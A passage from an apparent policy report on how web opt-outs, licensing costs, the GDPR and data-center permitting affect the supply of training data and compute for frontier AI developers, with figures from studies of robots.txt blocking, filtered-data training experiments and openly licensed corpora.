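European law gives robots.txt more weight, because the file can serve as the machine-readable opt-out from data mining. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) found that more than 93 percent of opt-outs in each of five countries are lines in robots.txt. A German ruling may soon clarify whether an opt-out written in ordinary prose can also count. The Federal Court of Justice is due to rule on December 17, 2026 in the photographer's case against LAION, according to *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), a German news report by Zeitgeistish.

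### The first large measurement

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of how many sites refuse. They studied 14,000 web domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public text collections widely used for pretraining. About 4,000 were the domains that supply the most tokens, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. They used a web archive to track each domain's robots.txt and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

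In mid-2023, robots.txt files restricted about 1 percent of the tokens in the three collections. By April 2024 they restricted 5 to 7 percent. Among the largest and best-maintained sources, the share rose within a year from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent, depending on the collection. The increase began right after OpenAI and Google published the names of crawlers that site owners could block. Terms of service restricted far more text, about 45 percent of C4.

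These figures measure what site owners said they wanted, not how much data developers lost. Longpre and colleagues counted a token as restricted if its site fully excluded at least one of seven organizations, including Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, two non-profits that archive the web. Among the largest sources in C4, sites had excluded OpenAI from 25.9 percent of tokens but Meta from only 4.1 percent. If both companies had obeyed every robots.txt file, Meta would have lost less than a sixth as many of these tokens as OpenAI.

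The files also came too late for text that developers already held. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, and a refusal written in 2024 does not delete existing copies. It does stop crawlers that comply with it from collecting new pages, so developers lose more as their old copies age. Some refusals also named the wrong crawlers, with 4.5 percent of sites excluding names that Anthropic said were not its own and omitting ClaudeBot, the one it uses.

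The 45 percent figure calls for even more caution, because it includes terms that forbid crawling in general, and most automatic crawlers ignore such terms. But it also indicates how much data developers could lose if courts began to enforce those terms. Losing 5 percent of the web would have little effect on a frontier developer, but losing 45 percent would come close to halving its data, which takes about 22 percent more compute to offset in the earlier scaling example.

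### Blocking in 2025 and 2026

Later studies found that refusal is common on popular sites and in the news business, and rare elsewhere. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) fetched robots.txt from the million most visited websites in September 2025. They found that 10.6 percent of these sites disallowed GPTBot across the whole site, as did 25.2 percent of the top thousand. Of 3,668 news outlets, 34.2 percent disallowed it, and the share was 55.4 percent among those that a media-rating site scored as highly factual. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that roughly 75 percent of the publishers in its sample blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2024, because a share of websites is not a share of tokens and each study chose different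 sites.

Growth in rules against AI crawlers seems to have slowed after an early surge. Liu and others found this pattern in a study of popular sites, described in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026). They also found a small but increasing number of sites that invite the crawlers in, presumably because their owners want chatbots to mention them.

In October 2026, Lawenda also crawled 3.4 million ordinary websites in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic. The true rates are probably higher, because he took his lists of sites from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.30 percent opted out, compared with 2.94 percent of the Slovak sites from Common Crawl.

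Site owners often did not choose the opt-out themselves. Shoptet, a company that runs online shops for small merchants, added a refusal of AI training to its customers' files in August or September 2026, unless they chose otherwise. That setting produced 78 percent of Czech opt-outs, and without it the Czech opt-out rate would fall to 0.84 percent. Where owners have to switch a refusal on themselves, at most 2.1 percent do. The law is unsettled on whether a default that the owner never looked at counts as the owner's decision, so an opt-out that a company sets for thousands of shops at once might not hold up in court.

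Cloudflare can change far more than Shoptet, because its network handles a large share of the world's web traffic and can block a crawler outright. Since July 2025 it has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* that, from September 15, 2026, Cloudflare would by default block training crawlers from pages with advertising unless the owner let them in. The default applies to new sites and to free customers who have never changed their settings.

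Some companies, however, use one crawler for both search and training. Southern (2026) pointed out in *Cloudflare's AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot* that sites refusing training could therefore disappear from Google's search results. Few owners would accept that, which gave Google a strong position. On the day the default took effect, Cloudflare announced in *Have it both ways* (2026) an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites stay in search while refusing training.

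Cloudflare also now writes its customers' choices into robots.txt, according to *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026). In Europe, this could make a technical block a legal opt-out as well. The effect is hard to measure from outside. Lawenda's count, for example, misses blocks inside Cloudflare's network because they leave no trace in the files he collected.

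### Whether crawlers obey

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt on a busy university website. They used four versions of the file for two weeks each, from almost no restrictions to a ban on everything for most crawlers. Under the ban, a crawler was allowed to fetch only robots.txt, so they measured its compliance by the share of its requests that went to that file.

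GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot complied completely with the full ban. ByteDance's crawler, Bytespider, which ByteDance had never promised would obey, had a compliance rate of about 3 percent. The rate was about 1 percent for headless browsers, which load pages without displaying them and are popular with anonymous scrapers. But only about 30 percent of GPTBot's requests kept to the permitted pages when a partial restriction left one section of the site open.

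This evidence covers one site over eight weeks, and some of the crawlers that ignored robots.txt may have been using another crawler's name. Still, the pattern makes sense, because large American developers have reputations to protect and lawsuits to defend, while anonymous scrapers have neither. Robots.txt therefore restricts mostly the companies that choose to respect it, which makes it a poor way to delay frontier AI if a less scrupulous rival is close behind. Even a developer that respects it may still end up with a blocked page in its data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that text from a site that blocks GPTBot could arrive through users' chats, if the site lets ChatGPT fetch pages to answer questions and the developer trains on those chats.

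### The price of permission

Developers can pay for guaranteed access. The parties rarely publish prices, but press reports and company statements give some idea of the amounts.

| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits |
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year |
| New York Times | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
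| Dotdash Meredith | OpenAI | At least $16 million a year |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | $5,000 per book for three years |

These deals date from 2024 and 2025, and several also cover the right to show articles in a chatbot's answers, so training rights alone would cost less. A developer that bought the first four at these prices would pay about $150 million a year. OpenAI's plans imply spending roughly $120 billion a year on compute, about 800 times as much, so deals of this size do not delay a leading developer.

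Licensing the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla in 2022 would cost about $54 billion at the HarperCollins price, counting each book as 100,000 words, or about 130,000 tokens. Frontier models now use far more text. Most web pages would surely sell for less than a published book, but nobody could negotiate with millions of owners one by one. Developers can afford to license the sources they want most and depend on free access for the rest.

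### How the GDPR reaches training data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including information that the person has made public. A large web crawl inevitably contains such information about Europeans, including their names, opinions and life stories. The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there, so a developer with users in the EU can't avoid the law by moving its data center to Texas.

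Every use of personal data needs one of six lawful bases. Consent is the best known, but a developer can't ask everyone whose name appears on the web. Most developers rely instead on legitimate interest, which has three conditions. The developer must have a lawful purpose, must need the data for that purpose, and must have interests that the person's own interests don't outweigh. Regulators and campaigners disagree mostly about the last condition. Someone who posted holiday photos in 2012 could hardly have expected a developer to train an AI model on them, but using one post among billions has little effect on the person who posted it. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as data about health, religion and political opinions, which is hard to filter out of web text.

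A person can object when a company processes their data on the basis of legitimate interest. The company then has to stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. Before training, it can comply by leaving that person's data out. Complying after training is much harder because a model doesn't store each document separately. Each batch of text slightly changes a huge number of parameters, and later batches change the same parameters again, so there is no separate record to delete.

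The reliable way to remove a person's data from a model is to retrain the model without it, but no developer would do that for one objection. Developers could split the training data into blocks and train a separate model on each. A deletion would then require retraining only one model, but a collection of small models is much weaker than one large model. Developers can also train the finished model not to produce certain facts, or filter its answers. These methods are cheap, though it is hard to prove that the information is gone. In practice, developers remove the person's data from future training sets and suppress it in the model's output.

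In a joint opinion in December 2024, national regulators accepted that legitimate interest can justify training. They also held that a model is not anonymous merely because its developer intended it to be, and that a regulator could order a company to erase an unlawfully created dataset or even an unlawfully created model. A deletion order would do far more damage than the fines, which can reach 4 percent of worldwide revenue. As with copyright, a negotiated change of practice is more likely.

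### Meta's European pause

Meta's dispute over European users' posts shows how long such a negotiation can take. In May 2024, Meta told its European users that from June 26 it would train AI on their public posts, photos and captions, with legitimate interest as its legal basis. Users could object through a form. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries, arguing that Meta should have asked for consent. Meta paused the plan on June 14 after a request from its lead regulator in Ireland.

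Regulators spent most of the following months deciding what the law meant. The Irish regulator asked its European counterparts for a common view, which they gave in the December opinion. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead with training on adults' public posts, with clearer notices and an easier objection form. On May 23 a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an emergency order to block it, and Meta started training on May 27.

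Meta had planned to start on June 26, 2024, so the delay was 335 days, or eleven months. In Britain, which kept a nearly identical law after leaving the EU, Meta announced in September 2024 that it would proceed, about three months after the pause. The data and the company were the same, so the difference came mostly from how long the regulators took.

The pause delayed Meta's use of European posts by eleven months, but it probably didn't measurably delay frontier training. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, less than six weeks after the pause began, and Llama 4 in April 2025, before it resumed using the posts. The law temporarily removed this data, but Meta had plenty of other text. European posts would mainly help a model with European languages, slang and local knowledge. Llama 4 disappointed many users, but it's hard to believe that the missing Facebook posts were the reason.

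Users who objected before May 27 kept their earlier posts out of the first round of training. Those who objected later could keep their posts out of future rounds, but they had no practical way to remove them from a finished model.

### The proposal to ease the rules

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening several of the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) describes it as a simplification of the rules.

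According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German explainer, the member states' text would amend the GDPR to state that companies may develop and run AI models on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. Developers often do this already, so the main change would be greater legal certainty. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* adds that the text would allow some use of sensitive data in training, with safeguards. The member states rejected a Commission proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, which could have put some datasets outside the GDPR.

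None of this is law yet. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the Parliament, the member states and the Commission must agree on a final text. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) found the camps in Parliament still far apart in October. In *AI*, a statement on the vote, the campaign group noyb calls the change a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. If the change passes, another pause like Meta's should be less likely, because regulators would no longer have to decide whether legitimate interest can cover training at all. They could still dispute whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

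### What the GDPR did to ordinary firms

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) covers many companies, not just Meta. It uses records from a global cloud-computing provider that show how much data each customer stored and how much computing it used every month from 2015 to 2021. The paper compares the change among EU firms after the GDPR took effect with the change among similar American firms in the same industries. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a worldwide fall in cloud prices, cancels out. This is a quasi-experiment because firms were not randomly assigned to the law, so the result depends on the two groups otherwise following the same trend.

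Two years after the GDPR took effect, EU firms stored 25.7 percent less data and used 15.4 percent less computation than if they had followed the American trend. The economists estimated from these changes that the law had raised the cost of data by 22.4 percent on average, and by 28.1 percent for software firms. Because data is a small part of what most firms spend, total variable production costs rose by only 0.6 percent in software, 0.2 percent in services and 0.1 percent in manufacturing.

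Perhaps the more interesting result for AI is that firms that kept less data also bought less computing, rather than more to make up for it, because computing is less useful with less data. Frontier developers likewise get the most from extra compute when their data grows with it.

These percentages are a poor guide to the effect on frontier developers. The study left out multinationals, which include every frontier developer with a European business. Cost increases were smaller for larger firms and for firms that rely heavily on computing, and frontier developers are extreme cases of both. A developer can also usually drop one group of web pages and train on others, while an ordinary firm's customer records are hard to replace. However, the cost estimates could be too low because they leave out lost innovation, such as research projects that firms abandoned because of the law.

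Even if the software figure did apply, a training budget growing 3.5-fold a year increases by 0.6 percent in about two days. The added cost is far too small to slow frontier training, so the GDPR could do so only by taking away data that developers can't replace.

### Who loses when access costs money

Large developers lose the least because they can pay for licences, have lawyers to deal with regulators, and hold copies of the web from before the refusals. A licence can also give them an advantage. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers admit OpenAI's crawlers under such deals but exclude others.

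A startup that wants to pretrain its own model has none of these advantages. It has to use public collections, obey the files and accept the risk of being sued. Many startups avoid the problem by only post-training a model whose developer has published its parameters, which needs much less web text. The cost of access therefore hurts small companies mainly when they try to compete with the leading developers at pretraining.

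Academics probably lose the most relative to their resources. At the HarperCollins price, a $1 million research grant would license 200 books. Most academics rely on Common Crawl, whose archive supports research in many fields besides AI. Longpre and colleagues found that 83 percent of sites that exclude any of the AI organizations they tracked exclude Common Crawl, and they describe academic and non-commercial users as "secondary victims" of a conflict between site owners and companies. The EU exempts research organizations from opt-outs, but this doesn't help a researcher whose crawler can't reach the page, or who relies on an archive that never collected it.

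The public supply of web text has not collapsed so far. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored samples of FineWeb, a cleaned English collection made from Common Crawl, for educational quality. The share of tokens that passed the threshold rose from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent since then. The losses are in particular kinds of text. The share of tokens from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent between the 2020 and 2025 releases. More than a fifth of the pre-2024 tokens in the collection's educational subset came from domains that now block Common Crawl from those pages, so researchers still have the old versions but can't update them.

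Paid access could still affect the frontier indirectly by leaving the leading developers with fewer competitors. If a later law slowed those developers, fewer outsiders would be ready to catch up, so the frontier would be delayed for longer.

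## How much a model loses when restricted data is left out

Developers lose text when a website blocks a crawler or a court forbids copying. This slows AI only if it makes their models less capable. A modest loss of web text seems to make very little difference to general ability. There is weaker evidence that the same is true for specialist knowledge and for the largest models.

### A quarter less text

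The loss formula gives a first estimate. Its data term is B/D^β, and Hoffmann and colleagues' original 2022 constants were B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For 15 trillion tokens, the data term is:

410.7 / (15 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.084

If restrictions remove a quarter of the tokens, the term is multiplied by (1/0.75)^0.28, an increase of about 8.4 percent. This raises the loss by about 0.007 nats, the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A model that would have given the correct next token a probability of 50 percent now gives it 49.65 percent.

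With the constants as corrected in 2024, the loss rises even less, by about 0.0035 nats, because the data term starts at only 0.032 and grows by 11 percent.

A larger model could make up the difference, as in the Chinchilla example. With the 2022 constants, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 30 percent more parameters. Total training compute would fall by about 3 percent because the larger model would train on fewer tokens, but the model would cost the developer more to run after training.

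Experiments are a better guide than the formula, mainly because the formula treats all tokens as interchangeable. Suppose that 1 percent of a model's text is about clinical medicine, and that losing the medical publishers raises the loss on that text by 0.5 nats. This would be a serious setback for anyone asking medical questions, but the average loss would rise by only 0.005 nats. A fact that appears on only three web pages, all of them blocked, would disappear from the model without visibly changing the average. Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted the formula to runs of at most 500 billion tokens, so using it at 15 trillion is a long extrapolation.

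### Leaving out the sites that refuse

The most direct test is in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025). They started with FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, and removed everything from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which was 8 percent of the tokens. They then trained two otherwise identical models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one using the full collection and the other using the filtered version. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the filtered data averaged 42.8 percent and the other 42.5 percent.

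That small lead is almost certainly noise. It comes entirely from WinoGrande, a test with two possible answers per question, on which the scores were 57.5 and 52.2. Without WinoGrande, the model with all the data leads 41.4 to 41.1. Both models also scored only 32 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25 percent, so they were unlikely to show a large difference.

The two models also trained on the same number of tokens, because the filtered collection still held far more than 100 billion, so the experiment measured the effect of changing the text rather than the effect of having less of it. A developer that already uses nearly all the good text it can find would face both effects, although the formula predicts that removing 8 percent of 15 trillion tokens would raise the loss by only 0.002 nats.

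Fan and colleagues next removed 1,158 news publishers altogether, which took out another 4 percent of the tokens. The average score was 42.6 percent. News seems easy to replace because other sites copy it. In the full collection, 0.354 percent of documents shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times page. Filtering out sites that had opted out lowered that share by only about a quarter, to 0.267 percent.

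Leaving out medical sites had a clearer effect. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the blocked sites and trained it on another 100 billion. When they added text from nine blocked medical sites, including WebMD and the JAMA Network, its score on questions about biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0 percent, and its score on a test of health and science claims rose from 44.5 to 46.9 percent. These gains are small, but they are larger than the variation among the versions without the medical text. Adding blocked news or mathematics sites had no consistent effect.

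### Opt-outs at 70 billion parameters

A Swiss public project applied the same kind of filter to the training data of much larger models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the larger one trained on 15 trillion tokens. The team applied the opt-outs in place in January 2025 to pages that crawlers had collected since 2013. The team estimates that this removed 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the multilingual ones.

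The team did not train a matching model on the unfiltered data, so the nearest comparison is Meta's Llama 3.1, which has versions in the same two sizes and was trained on a similar amount of text. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 |
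| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 |

At the smaller size, Apertus scores higher than Llama on both language and facts. At the larger size, it matches Llama on language but trails by almost eight points on facts. The extra parameters raised Llama's score on facts by 13.5 points and Apertus's by only two.

Perhaps large models can store rare facts that small ones can't, and many of those facts are in restricted text. Meta also trained Llama models on pirated books, so books may account for more of the gap than blocked websites do. But the two projects differed in many other ways. About 40 percent of Apertus's data was in languages other than English, and its training method hid about 2 percent of the tokens to stop the model from memorizing passages.

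Both models drew on largely the same filtered sources, so the small gain from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters suggests a problem with the larger training run. OLMo 2, another model whose training data is public, scored 62.0 on the same factual tests with only 32 billion parameters. The opt-outs probably explain only a small part of the larger model's weak result.

CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing center behind the project, released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026 with new abilities but no new test of data removal. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the original 70-billion-parameter model was still well behind open-weight models of similar size, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at a company that uses Apertus estimated that it had launched about two years behind the best American models. People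 who work with it blamed the excluded data for part of the gap, but closing it would also take more compute and investment. Missing web pages probably did not cause the weakness in programming, because so much code has an open license.

### Training only on openly licensed text

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) applied a much stricter rule, collecting only text that is in the public domain or whose owner lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Their eight-terabyte collection has 30 sources, including government documents, old books, research papers and open-source code. They used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

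The larger run is comparable to Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has the same number of parameters and was also trained on 2 trillion tokens. Comma's public page, *Comma v0.1-2T*, lists average scores on eleven tests of 57.4 percent for Comma and 55.8 percent for Llama 2. DeepSeekLLM, another model with a similar training budget, averaged 58.8 percent.

Comma's lead over Llama 2 depends on the two coding tests. Without them, Llama 2 is ahead by 62.1 to 60.6. Comma did worst on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, where it scored 64.4 percent against Llama 2's 76.2. Kandpal and colleagues link this weakness to a shortage of personal blogs and of pages about hobbies and sports, which rarely carry an open license.

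They found the same pattern in a more controlled test, in which they trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The model trained on their data scored higher on every test than those trained on three other openly licensed collections. The model trained on FineWeb scored higher than theirs on most tests, but not on MMLU or science exam questions.

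Openly licensed text was therefore good enough to train a model that matched a small one from 2023, but there is much too little of it for a frontier model. To train on 2 trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. The Chinese model Qwen3 8B, which beat Comma on most tests, trained on 36 trillion. The corrected formula implies that cutting the training data of a trillion-parameter model from 36 trillion tokens to 2 trillion would raise its loss by more than unlimited additional parameters could lower it.

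Other collections do little to change this. The multilingual Common Corpus has 2 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German, about 1 percent of what Apertus used. Later projects have stayed small or relaxed the rule. TinyComma, a model from *Anchored Decoding* (2026), has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on about 170 billion tokens of the Common Pile. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) combined the Common Pile with standard web collections and relied on their compilers to have checked for opt-outs.

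### What books and newspapers add

Norway's National Library holds digital copies of almost every book in Norwegian and about 85 percent of the country's newspapers. The government wanted to design a scheme to pay authors, so it asked the library to find out how much this material is worth to AI. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 256 billion tokens. The model whose dataset had 82 billion words, including publishers' books and newspapers, scored 6.73 percent higher on average across a set of Norwegian tests than the model whose dataset left them out and had 40 billion words.

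This result combines the effects of data quality and quantity, because the second collection was twice as large. Training required three passes over the smaller collection but only two over the larger one.

The researchers also continued training the first model on particular kinds of text. Newspapers raised its scores by 6.37 percent and nonfiction books by 3.22 percent, while fiction lowered them by 1.40 percent. They compared these models with a version without the extra training, so some of the gain may come from the additional training rather than the kind of text. The ranking of the three kinds of text is more reliable than the percentages, but it still depends on the tests, which did not reward storytelling. Fiction did make the model's writing more varied.

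A result more relevant to frontier developers is that the publishers' text made very little difference when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mainly on English. Mistral may have been trained on so much text that more added little, or its training data may already have included similar restricted works. Further training on instructions also narrowed the gap between the models with and without the publishers' text. Newspapers probably helped more in Norwegian than in the English experiment because the Norwegian web is small and has fewer other copies of the same facts.

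*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) studied commercial models instead of training new ones. Jia and Nagaraj chose 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3, a collection of about 195,000 pirated books compiled for AI training. They asked models to fill in a missing character's name in passages from each book. Models do better on famous books whether or not they trained on the full text, so simply comparing the two groups would mislead. To correct for this, they used the year of publication, which strongly affected whether a book got into Books3. The method works only if the year has no other effect on how well a model fills in the names.

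Jia and Nagaraj estimated that a book's inclusion in Books3 raised accuracy on their test by 21 to 23 percent for OpenAI's GPT models, and by 7 to 9 percent for Claude, Gemini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The effect was larger for less popular books, which people discuss less online. Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objected that the larger figure is an artifact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. The objection about narrowness is clearly right, since a model that can't name a character in a children's novel may still be excellent at programming, and Jia and Nagaraj themselves call the test relatively narrow.

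### Do larger models lose more?

The best argument against these reassuring results is that most of the experiments used small models. Jia and Nagaraj found a detectable effect of Books3 on the larger Llama model but not on the 8-billion-parameter one. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, found a similar difference between large and small models when they tested whether OpenAI's models recognized passages from 34 O'Reilly Media books. GPT-4o scored 82 percent on paywalled text, where chance is 50 percent, while the much smaller GPT-4o Mini showed no knowledge of the books.

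Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about New York Times articles, on which guessing would score 25 percent. Their small model trained on unfiltered data answered 28.9 percent correctly, the one trained on filtered data 27.5 percent, and GPT-4o 89.8 percent. The small models had learned almost nothing from the newspaper, so removing it could not lower their scores much, whereas a frontier model could lose more.

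But a model trained without restricted data seems to lose mostly factual knowledge. None of these studies shows that a large model reasons or programs worse without restricted books or news. Developers can also supply missing facts later by letting a model search the web or a licensed database, though publishers may challenge that too. Weaker factual recall would make a model less useful to lawyers or doctors, but it should have little effect on how fast AI systems improve at AI research.

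Another objection is that supposedly clean collections may contain text by models that trained on restricted works. Kandpal and colleagues excluded datasets generated by language models, but they gathered web pages and forum posts in late 2024, when people were already posting a lot of chatbot text. The Apertus team intentionally included some synthetic instructions. *MixtureVitae* (2025) fills the gaps in its permissively licensed text with synthetic data from permissively licensed models. Models trained on it beat those trained on other permissive collections, by a margin that grows with model size. But a developer can release a model under an open license without disclosing its training data, so some of that success may come indirectly from restricted works.

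This is a good objection to the claim that AI never needed restricted text, but a weaker one to the claim that developers can manage without it from now on. Developers can still use existing models that learned from restricted books to write new training text, unless a court bars the use of those models.

### The stock of public text

The loss from a restriction also depends on how much other text is left. In 2024, Villalobos and others at Epoch AI estimated that the world had about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, and they expected developers to be using all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. Leading models at the time trained on around 15 trillion tokens, according to Caputo, or about 5 percent of the estimated stock.

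If training compute grows fivefold a year and developers divide it evenly between larger models and more text, the amount of text they use grows about 2.2-fold a year (the square root of five). Going from 15 trillion tokens to the full stock of 300 trillion would then take 3.7 years. Developers would run out about four months sooner if laws removed a quarter of the stock, and about ten months sooner if laws removed half.

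Caputo described a slowdown in pretraining, which prominent researchers blamed on a shortage of text, but the slowdown has not lasted at OpenAI. The 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3 would be only 12 percent of the estimated stock of text, though the best text is a small part of that stock.

New text also keeps appearing. Common Crawl adds 3 to 5 billion pages a month and probably holds over 100 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*. Many of those pages are duplicates, advertisements or, increasingly, chatbot output. Developers can replace blocked pages with others as long as good text remains unused. The same opt-outs will harm their models more once they have used all of it.

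### What developers can use instead

Developers have several substitutes for fresh public text, and different laws apply to each.

| Substitute | Main legal limits | Main practical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated text | Copyright, and requests to remove works | Each pass teaches less |
| Synthetic text | Contracts that forbid training on a model's output | Errors and missing facts carry over |
| User data | Privacy law and promises to customers | Much of it is trivial or repetitive |
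| Commissioned expert work | Contracts, trade secrets and professional confidentiality | Experts write slowly |
| Tasks with checkable answers | Few, mainly copyright in existing problem sets | Much of the world has no answer key |

Repeating the remaining data is the simplest way to make up for what is lost. Muennighoff and others found in 2023 that up to about four passes over the same text work almost as well as new text, and that the benefit then declines quickly. A developer that lost a quarter of its tokens could replace them by repeating only a third of the rest once. Researchers are still looking for ways to get more out of each pass, for example in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026). But repeating a work doesn't give a developer any new right to use it. Users of The Stack v2, a large collection of public code used in the 2026 paper, must apply later removal requests,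 so they can't keep reusing a file after its owner has withdrawn it.

Synthetic text is harder for outsiders to use than for the leading developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using their models' output to build competing models. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, shows how hard it is to keep such text out. The project barred frontier models from writing the replies that its own model trained on, but an audit found text from those models in two places. In one, someone had rewritten 37 lines in a session with Claude. A frontier developer avoids this problem by generating text with its own models. It might still face a copyright claim if those models repeat protected passages, and courts have not settled whether text from a model trained on unlicensed works can be openly licensed.

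User data is valuable because it shows what people ask for and where the model fails. European privacy law applies directly to it, as Meta's eleven-month pause showed. Companies have usually promised business customers not to train on their data. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that quietly changing privacy terms to allow AI training could be unfair or deceptive. These rules mostly require companies to notify users and give them a choice, so they reduce the supply of user data without ending it.

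A developer can also pay experts to write text it lacks. If it hired 1,000 doctors at $100 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, it would spend $200 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of OpenAI's planned yearly spending on compute. If each doctor wrote 1,000 tokens an hour, together they would produce 2 billion tokens a year and need five years to match the roughly 10 billion tokens on the nine medical sites that Fan and colleagues studied. Commissioned text is therefore best for filling specific gaps. It can include doctors' own explanations of a disease, but not their patients' records, which they can't hand over.

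Tasks with checkable answers are the hardest for data law to restrict. Copyright covers the wording of a mathematics problem but not the mathematics, and a developer can generate millions of new problems and check the solutions by computer. The same method works for much of programming. A model won't learn obscure medical facts this way, but it can become better at the skills that matter most for building the next model. Each attempt at a problem takes compute, so a developer that replaces text with checkable tasks becomes more dependent on chips and data centers.

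## Permits, power and moratoriums: limits on building data centers

Developers can replace much of the text they lose by using more compute, but they need somewhere to run the chips. A large data center needs several public approvals, and in 2026 some American states stopped granting them. The industry measures these sites by the power they draw. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is enough for about a million American homes, so the neighbors and the utility will notice when someone builds a frontier-sized site.

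### The approvals a large site needs

| Approval | Who can withhold it | Usual way around a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City council or county board | Another town |
| Grid connection | Utility, grid operator and state utility regulator | A power plant on the site |
| Air permit for on-site gas | State environmental agency | Cleaner equipment, or grid power |
| Water supply and discharge | Local water supplier and state agencies | Cooling that uses less water |

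If a county board refuses to rezone land for a data center, the developer can try the next county. Finding another grid connection is harder, since usually only one utility can serve a site. Many developers now avoid waiting for a grid connection by building gas plants on site, which the industry calls behind-the-meter power. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, thinks the grid is growing too slowly and expects on-site plants to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028.

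But a gas plant needs an air permit. Thomas (2026) points out in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, an analysis for the data company Cleanview, that governors often control the offices that issue these permits. Developers who leave the grid therefore avoid the wait for a grid connection but depend more on the governor.

Concerns about water are often easier to settle, because a developer can choose a cooling system that uses less of it. But officials may not know how much water data centers use. Most operators in Texas had ignored state agencies' requests to report their water use, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

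One project in New Mexico shows how these approvals can accumulate. Oracle and the builder STACK Infrastructure planned a campus there for Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, with two gas plants of its own. Under federal air rules, a plant that could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year is a major source and faces a stricter review. The applicant asked for limits of 248.90 tons of nitrogen oxides at one plant and 249.97 tons at the other. The state environment department calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026). After about 7,155 public comments, the department ordered a hearing and postponed its decision by three months.

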